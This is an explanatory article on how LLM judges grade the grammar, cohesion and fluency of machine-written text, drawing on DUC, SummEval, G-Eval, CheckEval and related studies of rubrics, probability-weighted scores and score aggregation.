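# How LLM judges score the grammar, cohesion and fluency of machine-generated text

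## What grammar, cohesion and fluency mean, and why they are scored separately

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text, usually one written by another model. The prompt names a quality, may define it in a sentence or two, and tells the model to give a score, often a whole number from 1 to 5. Researchers adopted the method because human graders are slow and costly. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), an early trial, put the cost of grading 1,600 news summaries at about $3.20 and estimated that human graders would cost 10 to 20 times as much. Some judges give one overall grade, while others grade the same text several times, once for each quality, or criterion. The criteria for the writing itself often include grammar, cohesion and fluency. None of these measures truth, so an entirely false text can earn full marks on all three.

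### One passage, damaged three ways

Here is a short passage of the kind a language model writes when a user asks for a summary of a local news story:

> The library closed in March after a pipe burst on the second floor. Repairs took longer than planned because workers found asbestos in the ceiling. The building will reopen on Monday with a larger reading room.

Now the same passage with bad grammar:

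> The library close in March after a pipe bursted on the second floor. Repairs taked longer than planned because workers finds asbestos in the ceiling. The building will reopens on Monday with a larger reading room.

Grammar is a matter of whether sentences follow the rules of the language, including word forms, word order and agreement. The damaged passage breaks those rules five times, and a reader with a pen could circle each fault. In the next version every sentence is grammatical, but the links between the sentences are broken:

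> The library closed in March after a pipe burst on the second floor. However, they took longer than planned because workers found asbestos in the ceiling. Therefore it will reopen on Monday with a larger reading room.

"They" refers to nothing in the passage. "However" announces a contrast that never comes, and "therefore" makes the reopening a result of the asbestos. These are faults of cohesion, which means the visible links between sentences: pronouns, connectives, repeated words. The last version keeps its links and breaks no rule, yet hardly anyone would write it:

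> Closure of the library occurred in March subsequent to the bursting of a pipe on the second floor. A time longer than the planned one was taken by the repairs, asbestos having been found by workers in the ceiling. The reopening of the building, which will have a reading room that is larger, will be on Monday.

What this version lacks is fluency, the quality of reading naturally.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran perturbation tests, in which the experimenter damages a text in one known way and checks which scores fall. They used 18 kinds of fault and 1,000 original texts. They classed wrong verb forms and misspellings as grammar faults, and clumsy passives and needless repetition as fluency faults. They had no separate category for cohesion and put wrong connectives under coherence, along with shuffled sentences.

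Cohesion is easily confused with coherence, which is whether a text makes sense as a whole, with or without visible links between sentences. The following text has plenty of cohesion, because each sentence repeats a word from the one before, but it has no overall point: "The library closed in March. March was also the month of the school play. The play had a cast of forty." In the next example, no pronoun or connective joins the sentences, but readers infer that the cold burst the pipe: "A pipe burst on Tuesday night. Temperatures had fallen to minus ten."

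Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, call cohesiveness a necessary but not sufficient condition for coherence. The school play example shows that it is not sufficient. It is necessary only if cohesion includes any connection between pieces of content, even one the reader has to infer. If cohesion means only explicit links in the text, a passage can be coherent without it. The narrower sense is more useful for grading because cohesion and coherence can then fail separately.

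The presence of links also doesn't prove that they work. The passage with broken links contains more connectives than the original, so a grader who only counted connectives would score it higher. *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization* (Pitler, Louis and Nenkova, 2010) discusses how links break in summaries that a program assembles from copied sentences. The program may copy a sentence containing "he" or "but" without the earlier sentence that gave the word its meaning. The paper cites an earlier hand analysis in which unresolved references and unclear relations between sentences accounted for more than 30% of the revisions that automatic summaries needed.

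### From summarization contests to SummEval

The practice of scoring these qualities apart comes from human evaluation, and it is a good deal older than LLM judges. From 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized the Document Understanding Conference, or DUC, a series of contests for programs that summarize news. Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2005*, describes a contest in which 31 teams entered programs. Each program had to answer 50 complex questions in at most 250 words apiece, drawing on 25 to 50 newspaper articles for each question. Ten NIST assessors then graded the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on five linguistic qualities:

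- grammaticality: no fragments, missing parts, capitalization errors or stray formatting;
- non-redundancy: no needless repetition, including a full name where a pronoun would do;
- referential clarity: a reader can tell who or what each pronoun and noun phrase stands for;
- focus: every sentence bears on the rest of the summary;
- structure and coherence: the text builds from sentence to sentence and is more than a heap of related facts.

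A sixth grade covered content. None of the grades is named cohesion or fluency. The broken-links passage above would lose marks for referential clarity (the stray "they") and for structure (the false "therefore"). The unnatural passage would lose almost no marks, since its sentences are grammatical, clear, focused and in a sensible order. The lack of a grade for natural phrasing probably mattered little in 2005, because most of the programs copied whole sentences from professional journalists without rewording them, so stilted phrasing was not the typical fault.

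By 2020, summarization programs were writing their own sentences. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings that much of the later work on LLM judges uses as a benchmark. The ratings cover 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence and fluency concern the writing, while consistency (whether the facts match the article) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters) concern the content. According to *HaRiM+* (2022), the experts received new instructions after a first round of scoring, and their agreement improved.

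SummEval does not score grammar or cohesion separately. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* used a judge prompt that defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences, "whether they are well-written and grammatically correct", and coherence as the quality of all the sentences together. Grammar is therefore part of fluency, and cohesion, if it counts at all, is part of coherence. As a result, matching the SummEval experts' fluency scores does not establish that a judge can distinguish an ungrammatical sentence from an awkward one.

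Separate scores can show where a summary is weak. One summary in the collection, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, repeats words ("camera camera camera") but is factually accurate. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowdworkers' averages all fell between 2.8 and 3.2, which on their own would suggest a middling summary with no particular fault.

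Comparisons between raters like this one usually rest on one of three statistics. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, ignoring any constant gap between them. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose exactly the same score, beyond the matches expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters and can count small disagreements less than large ones. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose one rater gives three texts 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1. Kappa is −0.29, because the raters never choose the same score. Alpha is about 0.55 if it weights each disagreement by the square of the gap.

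### The same words, different meanings

Evaluators do not always mean the same thing by the same word. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers published from 2000 to 2019 at the main conferences on language generation and found 165 with a human evaluation. Those papers contained 478 separate evaluations of a single quality, under 204 different names. Where a paper defined the quality or quoted the question put to raters, Howcroft and colleagues used that to work out what the raters had really assessed, and they ended with 71 distinct criteria.

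Papers used "fluency" least consistently, in 15 different senses, including grammaticality alone, readability, likeness to human writing, and various combinations of these. "Coherence" had eight senses, and under one of them the raters had assessed fluency and grammar. In 279 of the 478 evaluations, the paper gave no definition.

The count of 15 may not be exact. Howcroft and colleagues tested how well their annotators agreed on which criterion a paper had measured, and alpha was 0.12 for nine people working alone and 0.25 for the five who agreed best. They revised their guidelines once more before the final count, but this kind of sorting clearly takes a lot of judgement. The low agreement also supports their complaint, since specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper often could not agree on what it had measured.

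They propose their own definition, in which a fluent text "flows well" and is not a sequence of unconnected parts. This makes links between sentences part of fluency, whereas SummEval's definition looks at sentences one at a time. Five polished sentences on five unrelated subjects would be fluent by SummEval's definition but not by theirs.

Belz and colleagues have since tried to supply a standard. Their taxonomy, QCET, combines the earlier material with a survey of 120 papers from 2022 to 2024. It now has 111 criteria and lists grammaticality, cohesiveness, coherence, readability and fluency separately. Its most useful distinction is between correctness and goodness. Grammaticality is a correctness criterion, so a grader counts errors and gives the top score to a text with none. Fluency is a goodness criterion. Even a text with no disfluency might read better with another word or a different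 sentence structure, so no one can state in general what a perfect score requires. Two graders who both award 5 for grammar therefore agree that the text has no errors, while two who both award 5 for fluency may only be equally strict.

QCET also separates fluency from readability. Very short sentences that all follow one pattern are easy to read but do not flow. The formal definition of fluency is almost uninformative: a better system is one whose output is more fluent. Belz and colleagues deliberately avoid words such as "grammatical" or "readable" in the definition because each would bring in another criterion. They explain the term in a separate note.

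When there is a conflict between a criterion's name, its definition and the question raters were asked, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what the raters answered. For an LLM judge, the question is the prompt. They reproduce a prompt from a 2025 paper in which Resendiz and Klinger ask a model to rate a text's fluency from 1 to 5 without defining fluency. The meaning of the score then depends on whatever sense of the word the model learned in training.

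The terms have no single meaning in commercial tools either. Microsoft offers ready-made LLM judges to customers of its Azure cloud service, including one for coherence and one for fluency. Each returns a score from 1 to 5, and by default a 3 is a pass. The fluency evaluator covers grammatical accuracy, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, coherence and overall readability. The coherence evaluator covers the logical order of ideas, clear connections between sentences, suitable transitions, and whether the response directly addresses the question. Coherence therefore has its own evaluator but is also part of fluency, cohesion is scored as part of coherence, and grammar has no separate score. Microsoft recommends running both evaluators to assess writing quality fully.

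The definitions give different results for the three damaged library passages. The table shows which scores should fall if a grader followed each set of definitions exactly.

| Damage | DUC 2005 questions | SummEval criteria | Azure evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad grammar | Grammaticality | Fluency | Fluency |
| Broken links | Referential clarity; structure and coherence | Coherence | Coherence and fluency |
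| Unnatural wording | None | Fluency | Fluency |

A fluency score of 2 from the Azure evaluator could thus come from any of the three faults. Two studies that both report "fluency" may have measured different things.

### Reasons for separate scores, and a reason for doubt

Despite this muddle, the best argument for scoring the three separately, instead of giving one overall grade, is practical. The faults have different causes, and fixing one does nothing for another. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* mentions a program whose summaries were mostly a little ungrammatical because it separated every punctuation mark from the word before it. A few lines of code would fix that. Pronouns with no clear referent needed different fixes, which took more thought. In DUC 2005, some teams tried to work out what each pronoun referred to, some added the preceding sentence for context, and some removed every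 sentence that contained a pronoun.

An overall grade also hides which fault occurred. In the 2006 results, one program averaged 3.82 for grammaticality and 2.30 for structure and coherence, while another averaged 3.02 and 3.08. The two programs' overall means are almost equal (3.06 and 3.05), but their developers needed different advice because the first program wrote more grammatical sentences and the second organized its text better.

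Asking graders for one overall impression does not solve the problem, because each grader weighs the qualities differently. The 2006 assessors also gave every summary an overall grade, meant to be a gut reaction to its content and readability together. Dang fitted a regression for each of the ten assessors to estimate how much each separate score contributed to that grade. The weight on structure and coherence ranged from −0.05 for one assessor to 0.53 for another. The weight on grammar was at most about 0.10, so a program's grammar could have worsened noticeably with little effect on its overall grade.

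Changing a system can also affect one quality without affecting another. Between 2005 and 2006 the contestants as a group improved on focus but not on referential clarity or structure. To save room, some of the 2005 programs cut phrases out of the sentences they had copied, which can harm the grammar but doesn't change the order of the sentences. Dang gives a more modest reason for the separate scores in that contest, which is that a team without the resources to work on all six could concentrate on the ones it cared about.

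Most researchers now report several measures of text quality separately. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, call reducing text quality to a single value a fundamental oversimplification. In their survey, the share of text-generation papers that evaluated several metrics individually rose from 83.9% in 2022 to 88.0% in 2024. Many of those metrics are formulas that don't use a judge, and their names are also used inconsistently. For example, the "coherence" metric that the paper describes measures how similar a text is to the prompt that produced it.

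Overlapping definitions weaken the case for separate scores. If fluency includes grammar, a grammar score and a fluency score partly measure the same thing. The overlap also gives any average of the scores an unintended weighting. Suppose a judge's fluency score depends half on grammar and half on naturalness, and a researcher averages the grammar, cohesion and fluency scores equally. Grammar then makes up half of the result, cohesion a third and naturalness a sixth.

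Qualities with different definitions can still receive similar scores. Pitler and colleagues used the human scores from the 2006 contest to calculate how similarly each pair of qualities ranked the competing programs. Referential clarity and focus correlated at 0.89, and focus and structure at 0.80, so a program's rank on one of these was a fairly good guide to its rank on the others. Grammar correlated less strongly, at 0.54 with structure and 0.24 with focus. This suggests that a grammar score adds separate information, but that there is a weaker case for separately scoring referential clarity, focus and structure, which all concern how sentences hold together.

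Pitler and colleagues attribute the overlap to the raters, who they say can hardly judge one quality while ignoring the rest. The overlap could also come from the texts. A program that copies consecutive sentences from a single article keeps the article's references, focus and order, so the three qualities would rise together even under a perfect grader. The simple program that NIST entered for comparison did this, and it came first on all three but only eleventh on grammar. Correlations between finished texts cannot separate the two explanations, but a perturbation test can because the experimenter knows which quality has changed.

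Human raters do not always keep these qualities separate. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first tried SummEval's four criteria and found almost no agreement between annotators. The annotators seemed to have trouble telling the criteria apart, so the study dropped fluency and relevance and kept coherence and consistency. SummEval's experts did better after their second set of instructions, which suggests that the number of qualities a set of scores measures depends on the raters' training as well as the rubric's wording.

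## How a judge turns a text into scores

An LLM judge usually gets all its instructions in one prompt and keeps no memory of the texts it graded before, so anything the researcher wants it to consider has to be in that prompt.

### A single grading call

Here is an invented prompt for grading cohesion, filled in with the library passage whose links are broken:

> Rate the cohesion of the following summary of a local news story. Cohesion means that the visible links between sentences (pronouns, connectives, repeated words) are clear and correct.
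>
> 5 = every link is clear and correct. 3 = some links are unclear or wrong, but a reader can still follow the text. 1 = most links are missing or misleading. Use 2 and 4 for cases in between.
>
> Summary: "The library closed in March after a pipe burst on the second floor. However, they took longer than planned because workers found asbestos in the ceiling. Therefore it will reopen on Monday with a larger reading room."
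>
> First list any faulty links. Then write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5.

The first two sentences are the task description. The kind of text matters because a sentence fragment that looks wrong in a news summary is ordinary in a chat message. The next line names and defines the criterion, and the line after completes the rubric by describing points on the scale. Many researchers leave out these descriptions. Scales range from two points (yes or no) to 101 (0 to 100).

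The text to be graded comes next in the prompt. A judge can grade grammar, cohesion and fluency from this text alone, though some prompts also include the source. To grade a news summary's factual consistency, the judge would need the original article to compare it with.

The last line requires a written analysis before the score. This order matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the judge first writes that "they" refers to nothing, that finding can affect the score, whereas an analysis written after the score can only justify it.

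### Reading the score

The simplest way to get a score is to take the digit the judge writes. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with this. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Judges also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so texts often get the same score despite small differences between them.

Their solution uses information that the written digit throws away. Before a model writes the score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each of the digits. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

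expected score = Σ s × P(s)

Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.20 to the scores 1 to 5. The most likely digit is 4, but the expected score is

(1 × 0) + (2 × 0.05) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.50) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.85

For a second text, the probabilities might be 0, 0, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The most likely digit is again 4, but the expected score is 4.30, so the two texts no longer tie. If some probability falls on tokens that are not valid scores, the researcher first divides the probability of each valid score by the total probability of all valid scores.

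An expected score can also hide a split in the judge's probabilities. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 and 0.5 to a score of 4, the expected score is 3, which the judge gave zero probability. A researcher who cares about such splits has to keep the whole distribution.

G-Eval was the origin of this way of reading an LLM judge. An earlier method, GPTScore, also used probabilities, but those of the words in the text under evaluation, on the assumption that a model finds good writing more probable. G-Eval uses the probabilities of the scores. Its procedure has four steps:

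1. The researcher writes a task description and a definition of one criterion.
2. The model turns these into a short list of evaluation steps.
3. The researcher puts the description, definition, steps, news article and summary into one prompt, which ends with a form: the name of the criterion and a blank for the score.
4. The judge fills in the blank, and the researcher computes the expected score.

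The model writes the evaluation steps from only the task description and the criterion's definition, so they are general instructions rather than an analysis of a particular summary. The steps can also change the criterion. In G-Eval's example, the definition of coherence comes from the DUC question about structure and concerns how a summary builds from sentence to sentence. But one of the model's steps is to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which SummEval scores separately as relevance.

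OpenAI did not give users GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 20 times and used the frequency of each score as its probability. For the first example above, a typical result would be one 2, five 3s, ten 4s and four 5s, which average 3.85. With that example's probabilities, the standard error of a 20-answer average is about 0.18, so a difference of 0.1 between two texts could easily be due to chance.

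On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.514 with the experts over the four criteria. The correlation was 0.502 without the probabilities used to compute the expected score, and 0.500 without the evaluation steps. For fluency, the probabilities raised GPT-4's correlation only from 0.505 to 0.506, but they raised that of the weaker GPT-3.5 from 0.339 to 0.424.

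The method works less well when the judge writes an analysis before giving a score. Once a judge has written that two links are wrong, nearly all the probability may fall on one digit, so the expected score will be close to the written one. A different analysis of the same text might have led to another digit. To capture that variation, the researcher has to generate the whole answer several times and average the scores, which takes more computation.

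### All criteria in one call, or one at a time

A researcher can ask a judge for several scores at once. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small language models on children's stories and used GPT-4 to grade what the models wrote. They presented each text to GPT-4 as the work of a student who had been given the beginning of a story, often cut off mid-sentence, and had written the rest. GPT-4 first writes a general assessment, covering grammar and consistency with the beginning. It then grades grammar, creativity, consistency and sometimes plot out of 10, and guesses the student's age. For each model, Eldan and Li averaged the grades over about 50 story beginnings, with 10 completions of each.

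This method is cheap and produced a useful profile of each model. As training went on, the grammar score levelled off earlier than the scores for creativity and consistency. But the prompt defines neither the criteria nor the points on the scale. GPT-4's own completions averaged 9.93 for consistency and only 8.75 for grammar. Since GPT-4 rarely makes mistakes in simple English, a grammar score of 8 or 9 may not mean a story contains errors.

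In Eldan and Li's worked example, a small model continues a story about a girl in a thunderstorm, and GPT-4 gives it 8 out of 10 for grammar because of "a few minor errors". Eldan and Li omit GPT-4's list of the errors, and the printed continuation has no obvious ones. A written analysis gives a judge's reason for a score, but someone still has to check whether that reason is true.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) used a compact version of this design for a newer set of stories. One call returns scores from 0 to 100 for originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality. Each criterion has a one-line definition, and the one for grammar excludes spacing and capitalization. The judge must answer in a fixed format, with a short explanation before the scores. The format includes a sample explanation that criticizes the phrasing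 of an imaginary story. This could make the judge more likely to repeat that criticism, but Finke and colleagues did not test this.

They graded 200 stories from each model. The older TinyStories model nearly matched their best model on grammar but did worse on the other three scores, so scores from a single call can differ when the models differ enough. The 101-point scale allows small differences, but the prompt doesn't explain how a story that deserves 74 differs from one that deserves 71.

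When a judge scores several criteria in one call, the scores it has already written can influence the later ones. Using a separate call for each criterion prevents this, though it doesn't guarantee that the scores will be independent. It also lets the researcher write a full rubric for each criterion without making any one prompt very long. However, three criteria then need three calls, each with its own copy of the text.

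### Checklists, marked errors and pairwise choice

Some designs, such as *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), replace the rating with simpler yes/no questions. People first divide each criterion into parts. For the fluency of a summary, these include formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They write a starting question for each part, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds more questions, some on new points and some more specific, such as whether names are spelled correctly. It then filters out questions that are redundant, that stray from the definition, or for which "yes" would not mean better writing. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

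Lee and colleagues compared this checklist method with G-Eval's rating prompts on 12 judge models. Averaged over SummEval's four criteria, the checklist raised GPT-4o's correlation with the experts from 0.32 to 0.50, and that of the open model Mistral-Small from 0.18 to 0.45. GPT-4 Turbo, which already did well with ratings, gained only 0.01. The comparison may overstate the checklist's advantage. They drew a single answer from each judge, so the G-Eval scores seem to be single written digits rather than expected scores.

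The 12 judges also agreed with one another more often, and their Krippendorff's alpha on SummEval rose from 0.09 to 0.48. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the study's two agreement statistics can differ widely on the same ratings. For the large judges' ratings of chat replies, alpha was 0.01 and kappa was 0.51 without the checklist, but both were 0.67 with it.

A checklist shows which answers produced a score. One chat reply in the study scored 0.88 for naturalness, with seven "yes" answers and one "no". The "no" was for a question about whether each sentence related to the topic, which arguably has little to do with naturalness. Splitting a criterion into questions lets readers see when a loosely related question affects the score, but doesn't prevent it.

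Yes/no answers also don't show how serious a problem is. The ungrammatical library passage has five wrong verb forms. If an editor corrected four of them, the answer to "Are all the verb forms correct?" would still be "no". Every question counts equally, so a checklist with four questions about spelling and one about word order gives spelling four times the weight of word order. For fluency, the checklist matched human ratings better than G-Eval did among good summaries (0.34 against 0.16) but worse among poor ones. Lee and colleagues suspect the human raters based their ratings more on overall readability than on the strict definition of fluency.

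In another design, the judge marks the faults in the text. *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) gives five open-weight models the same text and one criterion. Each model copies out every faulty stretch of text, explains the fault and rates its severity from 1 to 5. It then grades the whole text in words, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The prompt requires at least one marked fault for any grade below "Excellent". A sixth model merges the five lists of faults, and the final score is the average of the five grades.

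This output is the most useful to anyone correcting the text. Five experts checked the faults marked in 40 machine-written basketball reports. They accepted 83% of the marked passages as real errors but judged only 63% of the explanations fully correct. Kartáč and colleagues also trained a single small model to imitate the six, for which the corresponding figures were 72% and 39%. These percentages cover only the faults the models marked, so they do not measure how many errors the models missed.

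Marking faults works best for grammar, because the judge can copy out a wrong verb form. A missing connective is harder to mark, since there is no word to copy. No formula converts the number and severity of the faults into a score, so two texts with identical lists of faults could get different scores.

Switching a scale in the prompt from words to numbers had little effect on the five models' average correlation with human scores, but it had a large effect on some individual models. Removing the prompt's rules, including the one about justifying low grades, lowered the average correlation by as much as 5.6 percentage points.

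In pairwise choice, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one on the chosen criterion. This method needs no rating scale, so nobody has to define what a score of 3 means. But the choice doesn't show how good either text is, because the winner may be nearly as ungrammatical as the loser. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since comparing every pair among n texts takes n(n − 1)/2 choices, or 120 for the 16 summaries of one SummEval article.

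Studies cited in *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) have found that the order of the two texts can affect the judge's choice. Careful researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the work. Siro and colleagues also mention PAIRS, a method that uses the judge's uncertainty to guide the comparisons, so researchers don't have to run them all.

The table shows how many answers the judges would have to generate to score all 1,600 SummEval summaries on grammar, cohesion and fluency.

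| Design | Answers to generate |
|---|---|
| All three criteria in one call | 1,600 |
| One call per criterion | 4,800 |
| One call per criterion, 20 answers each | 96,000 |
| Checklist, one prompt per criterion | 4,800 |
| Marked errors, five models and a sixth to merge | 28,800 |
| Pairwise choice, every pair, one order | 36,000 |
| Pairwise choice, every pair, both orders | 72,000 |

The cost of judging depends on the length of the answers as well as their number. Lee and colleagues allowed 20 tokens for a rating and 200 for a set of checklist answers. Running their checklists for SummEval's four criteria on all 1,600 summaries cost about $22 with GPT-4o.

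### How much the rubric matters

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a 2025 AAAI conference paper, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with a detailed rubric, using eight collections of human ratings that cover 34 criteria. They used three prompts of increasing detail. The first contains only an instruction to rate the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second adds the name of a criterion, and the third adds its definition and a description of every point on the scale.

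They also tried perplexity, which needs no grading prompt and measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, then raising *e* to that average. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means the wording was close to what the model predicted.

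Naming the criterion in the prompt helped, but adding a full rubric made little further difference. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric. With full rubrics, the correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352 for the small Llama 3 8B but fell from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium. Full rubrics were more useful for unusual criteria, such as how far a story obeys common sense.

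For some qualities of the writing itself, perplexity did better than any of the prompts. These are correlations with human ratings, averaged over the judge models:

| Criterion | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.466 |

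The readability figure may be unreliable. The readability ratings come from the same collection as the harmlessness ratings, which have a perfect correlation (1.000) with perplexity in the same results. That would be very surprising unless only a few texts were involved.

In the fluency row, scores from a prompt that never mentioned fluency predicted the human fluency ratings as well as scores from a prompt that defined it in full. The models may have already understood the word much as the raters did, or they may have given a general impression of quality under every prompt, and the correlations fit both explanations.

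Perplexity can't replace a set of separate scores, because it gives one number per text. It also rewards predictable wording, so an unusual but well-written sentence may score badly.

Models might write better rubrics than people do if they already apply their own standards of good writing. Siro and colleagues tested this with five judges, all released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Each model read a description of a task and wrote its own criteria, with definitions and scales. It then used them to score texts from four collections: news summaries from SummEval, summaries of biomedical papers, chat replies and answers to users' instructions.

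The models usually wrote five to eight criteria per collection. For SummEval, 20% to 80% of these matched one of the human criteria, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included examples. To test consistency, Siro and colleagues had each judge score the texts twice, once with sample scores in the prompt and once without. For SummEval, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.90 when the judges used their own rubrics and at 0.53 to 0.82 when they used the human ones.

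For chat replies, all five judges in the study by Siro and colleagues were more consistent with the human rubrics (0.89 to 0.95) than with their own (0.57 to 0.89). This does not support the study's conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics best.

A rubric written by one model also did not always work for another. When all the judges applied Llama's rubric to short chat replies, they agreed well, with an alpha of 0.81 for fluency and 0.79 for coherence. On long, technical biomedical summaries, they barely agreed on coherence, with an alpha of 0.03.

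A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can apply an odd definition the same way every time. When a model invents a criterion, nobody has rated the texts on it yet, so checking its scores against people's requires new human ratings. The study's correlations with human scores come from judges using the human rubrics. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.58 on SummEval and from −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries.

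### Combining the scores

Researchers often want to combine the scores for each criterion into a single number, for example to choose between two versions of a model. They usually take the arithmetic mean, which lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. The mean is therefore a poor choice when failing one criterion makes a text useless.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, faced this problem in a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. One such method is steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes, to push its output towards a concept. If the push is too strong, the model may mention the concept constantly and produce gibberish. An LLM judge therefore gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2: for whether the concept appears, for whether the response follows the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall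 score is their harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lowest score than the arithmetic mean is. For scores of 2, 2 and 1, the harmonic mean is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. For scores of 2, 2 and 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the usual convention sets the result to 0, the value the harmonic mean approaches as the lowest score approaches 0.

Later papers describe the rule differently. For example, *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the AxBench rubrics, calls it a harmonic mean with a zero gate, meaning that a response that gets 0 on any criterion gets 0 overall. This makes the convention explicit without changing the result.

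| Three scores | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean with zero gate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean cannot distinguish the last two rows, although one response is passable throughout and the other has failed completely on one criterion.

The harmonic mean makes the boundary between 0 and 1 very important. If the other two scores are both 2, raising the fluency score from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the overall score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. A judge that gives 0 slightly too often can therefore sharply lower a system's results, so the rubric needs to define that boundary with particular care.

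The effect of the harmonic mean also depends on the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, no score can be zero, so one low score can't reduce the mean to zero. A text with scores of 5, 5 and 1 has a harmonic mean of 2.14, which is lower than its arithmetic mean of 3.67 but well above its lowest score, 1.

The order of the calculations also affects a system's score. Suppose a system writes two responses, one with scores of 2, 2 and 2 and the other with 2, 2 and 0. If the researcher first combines each response's scores with the harmonic mean, the results are 2 and 0, and the system's average is 1. If the researcher first averages each criterion over the two responses, the scores become 2, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.5, which hides the failed response. Expected scores can also hide a failure. If a judge assigns 95% probability to a fluency score of 0 and the other 5% to a 1, the expected score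 is 0.05, which does not trigger the gate.

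## Grading grammar

A grammar score can reflect whether a sentence follows the rules of the language (grammaticality), whether native speakers accept it (acceptability), or how much probability a language model assigns it. Grammar still looks like the easiest of the three criteria to grade, because a reader can point to each mistake.

A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, rates "The moon emerge" as more probable than "The moons emerge". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) use this example in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* and explain that people seldom have reason to mention more than one moon.

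People can also disagree with the rules. "James is pleasant to flee from" is grammatical, because James is the person one flees from. "James is apt to flee from" is not, because it makes James the one who flees and leaves "from" without an object. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reports that half of the roughly 20 people who compared these two sentences chose the ungrammatical one.

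"Prepositions are good to end sentences with" breaks a rule that some schools teach but that linguists do not count as part of a native speaker's grammar. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) left such examples out of the data they collected for *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. A prompt that asks a judge whether a text is "grammatically correct" does not specify whether such rules count.

### Ways to measure grammar

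The most direct method is to ask a judge for a rating. Tang and Qu's scale runs from 1 ("completely impossible") to 5 ("completely natural"), so it measures acceptability more than conformity to rules. A rating works for any text, but it is vulnerable to "yes" bias, the tendency of some models to approve any sentence. A model with this bias does well on good sentences and badly on faulty ones.

Asking the model which of two sentences is better prevents it from approving both. But this requires a second sentence, which a researcher grading a finished summary usually doesn't have.

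A classifier can grade grammar without a prompt or a comparison. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman built the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) from 10,657 example sentences in 23 linguistics publications and labeled each one with the judgment given in its source. A model trained on CoLA classifies each sentence as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so researchers can report the share of acceptable sentences in a text. Some researchers use the same classifiers to score fluency.

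CoLA's labels limit what such a classifier can learn. Five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted the label on 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute up to two of those percentage points to errors in scanning the publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that always answered "acceptable" would be right about 70% of the time without detecting any errors. The classifier also reads each sentence alone, so it misses faults that depend on the sentence before, such as an unexplained change of tense.

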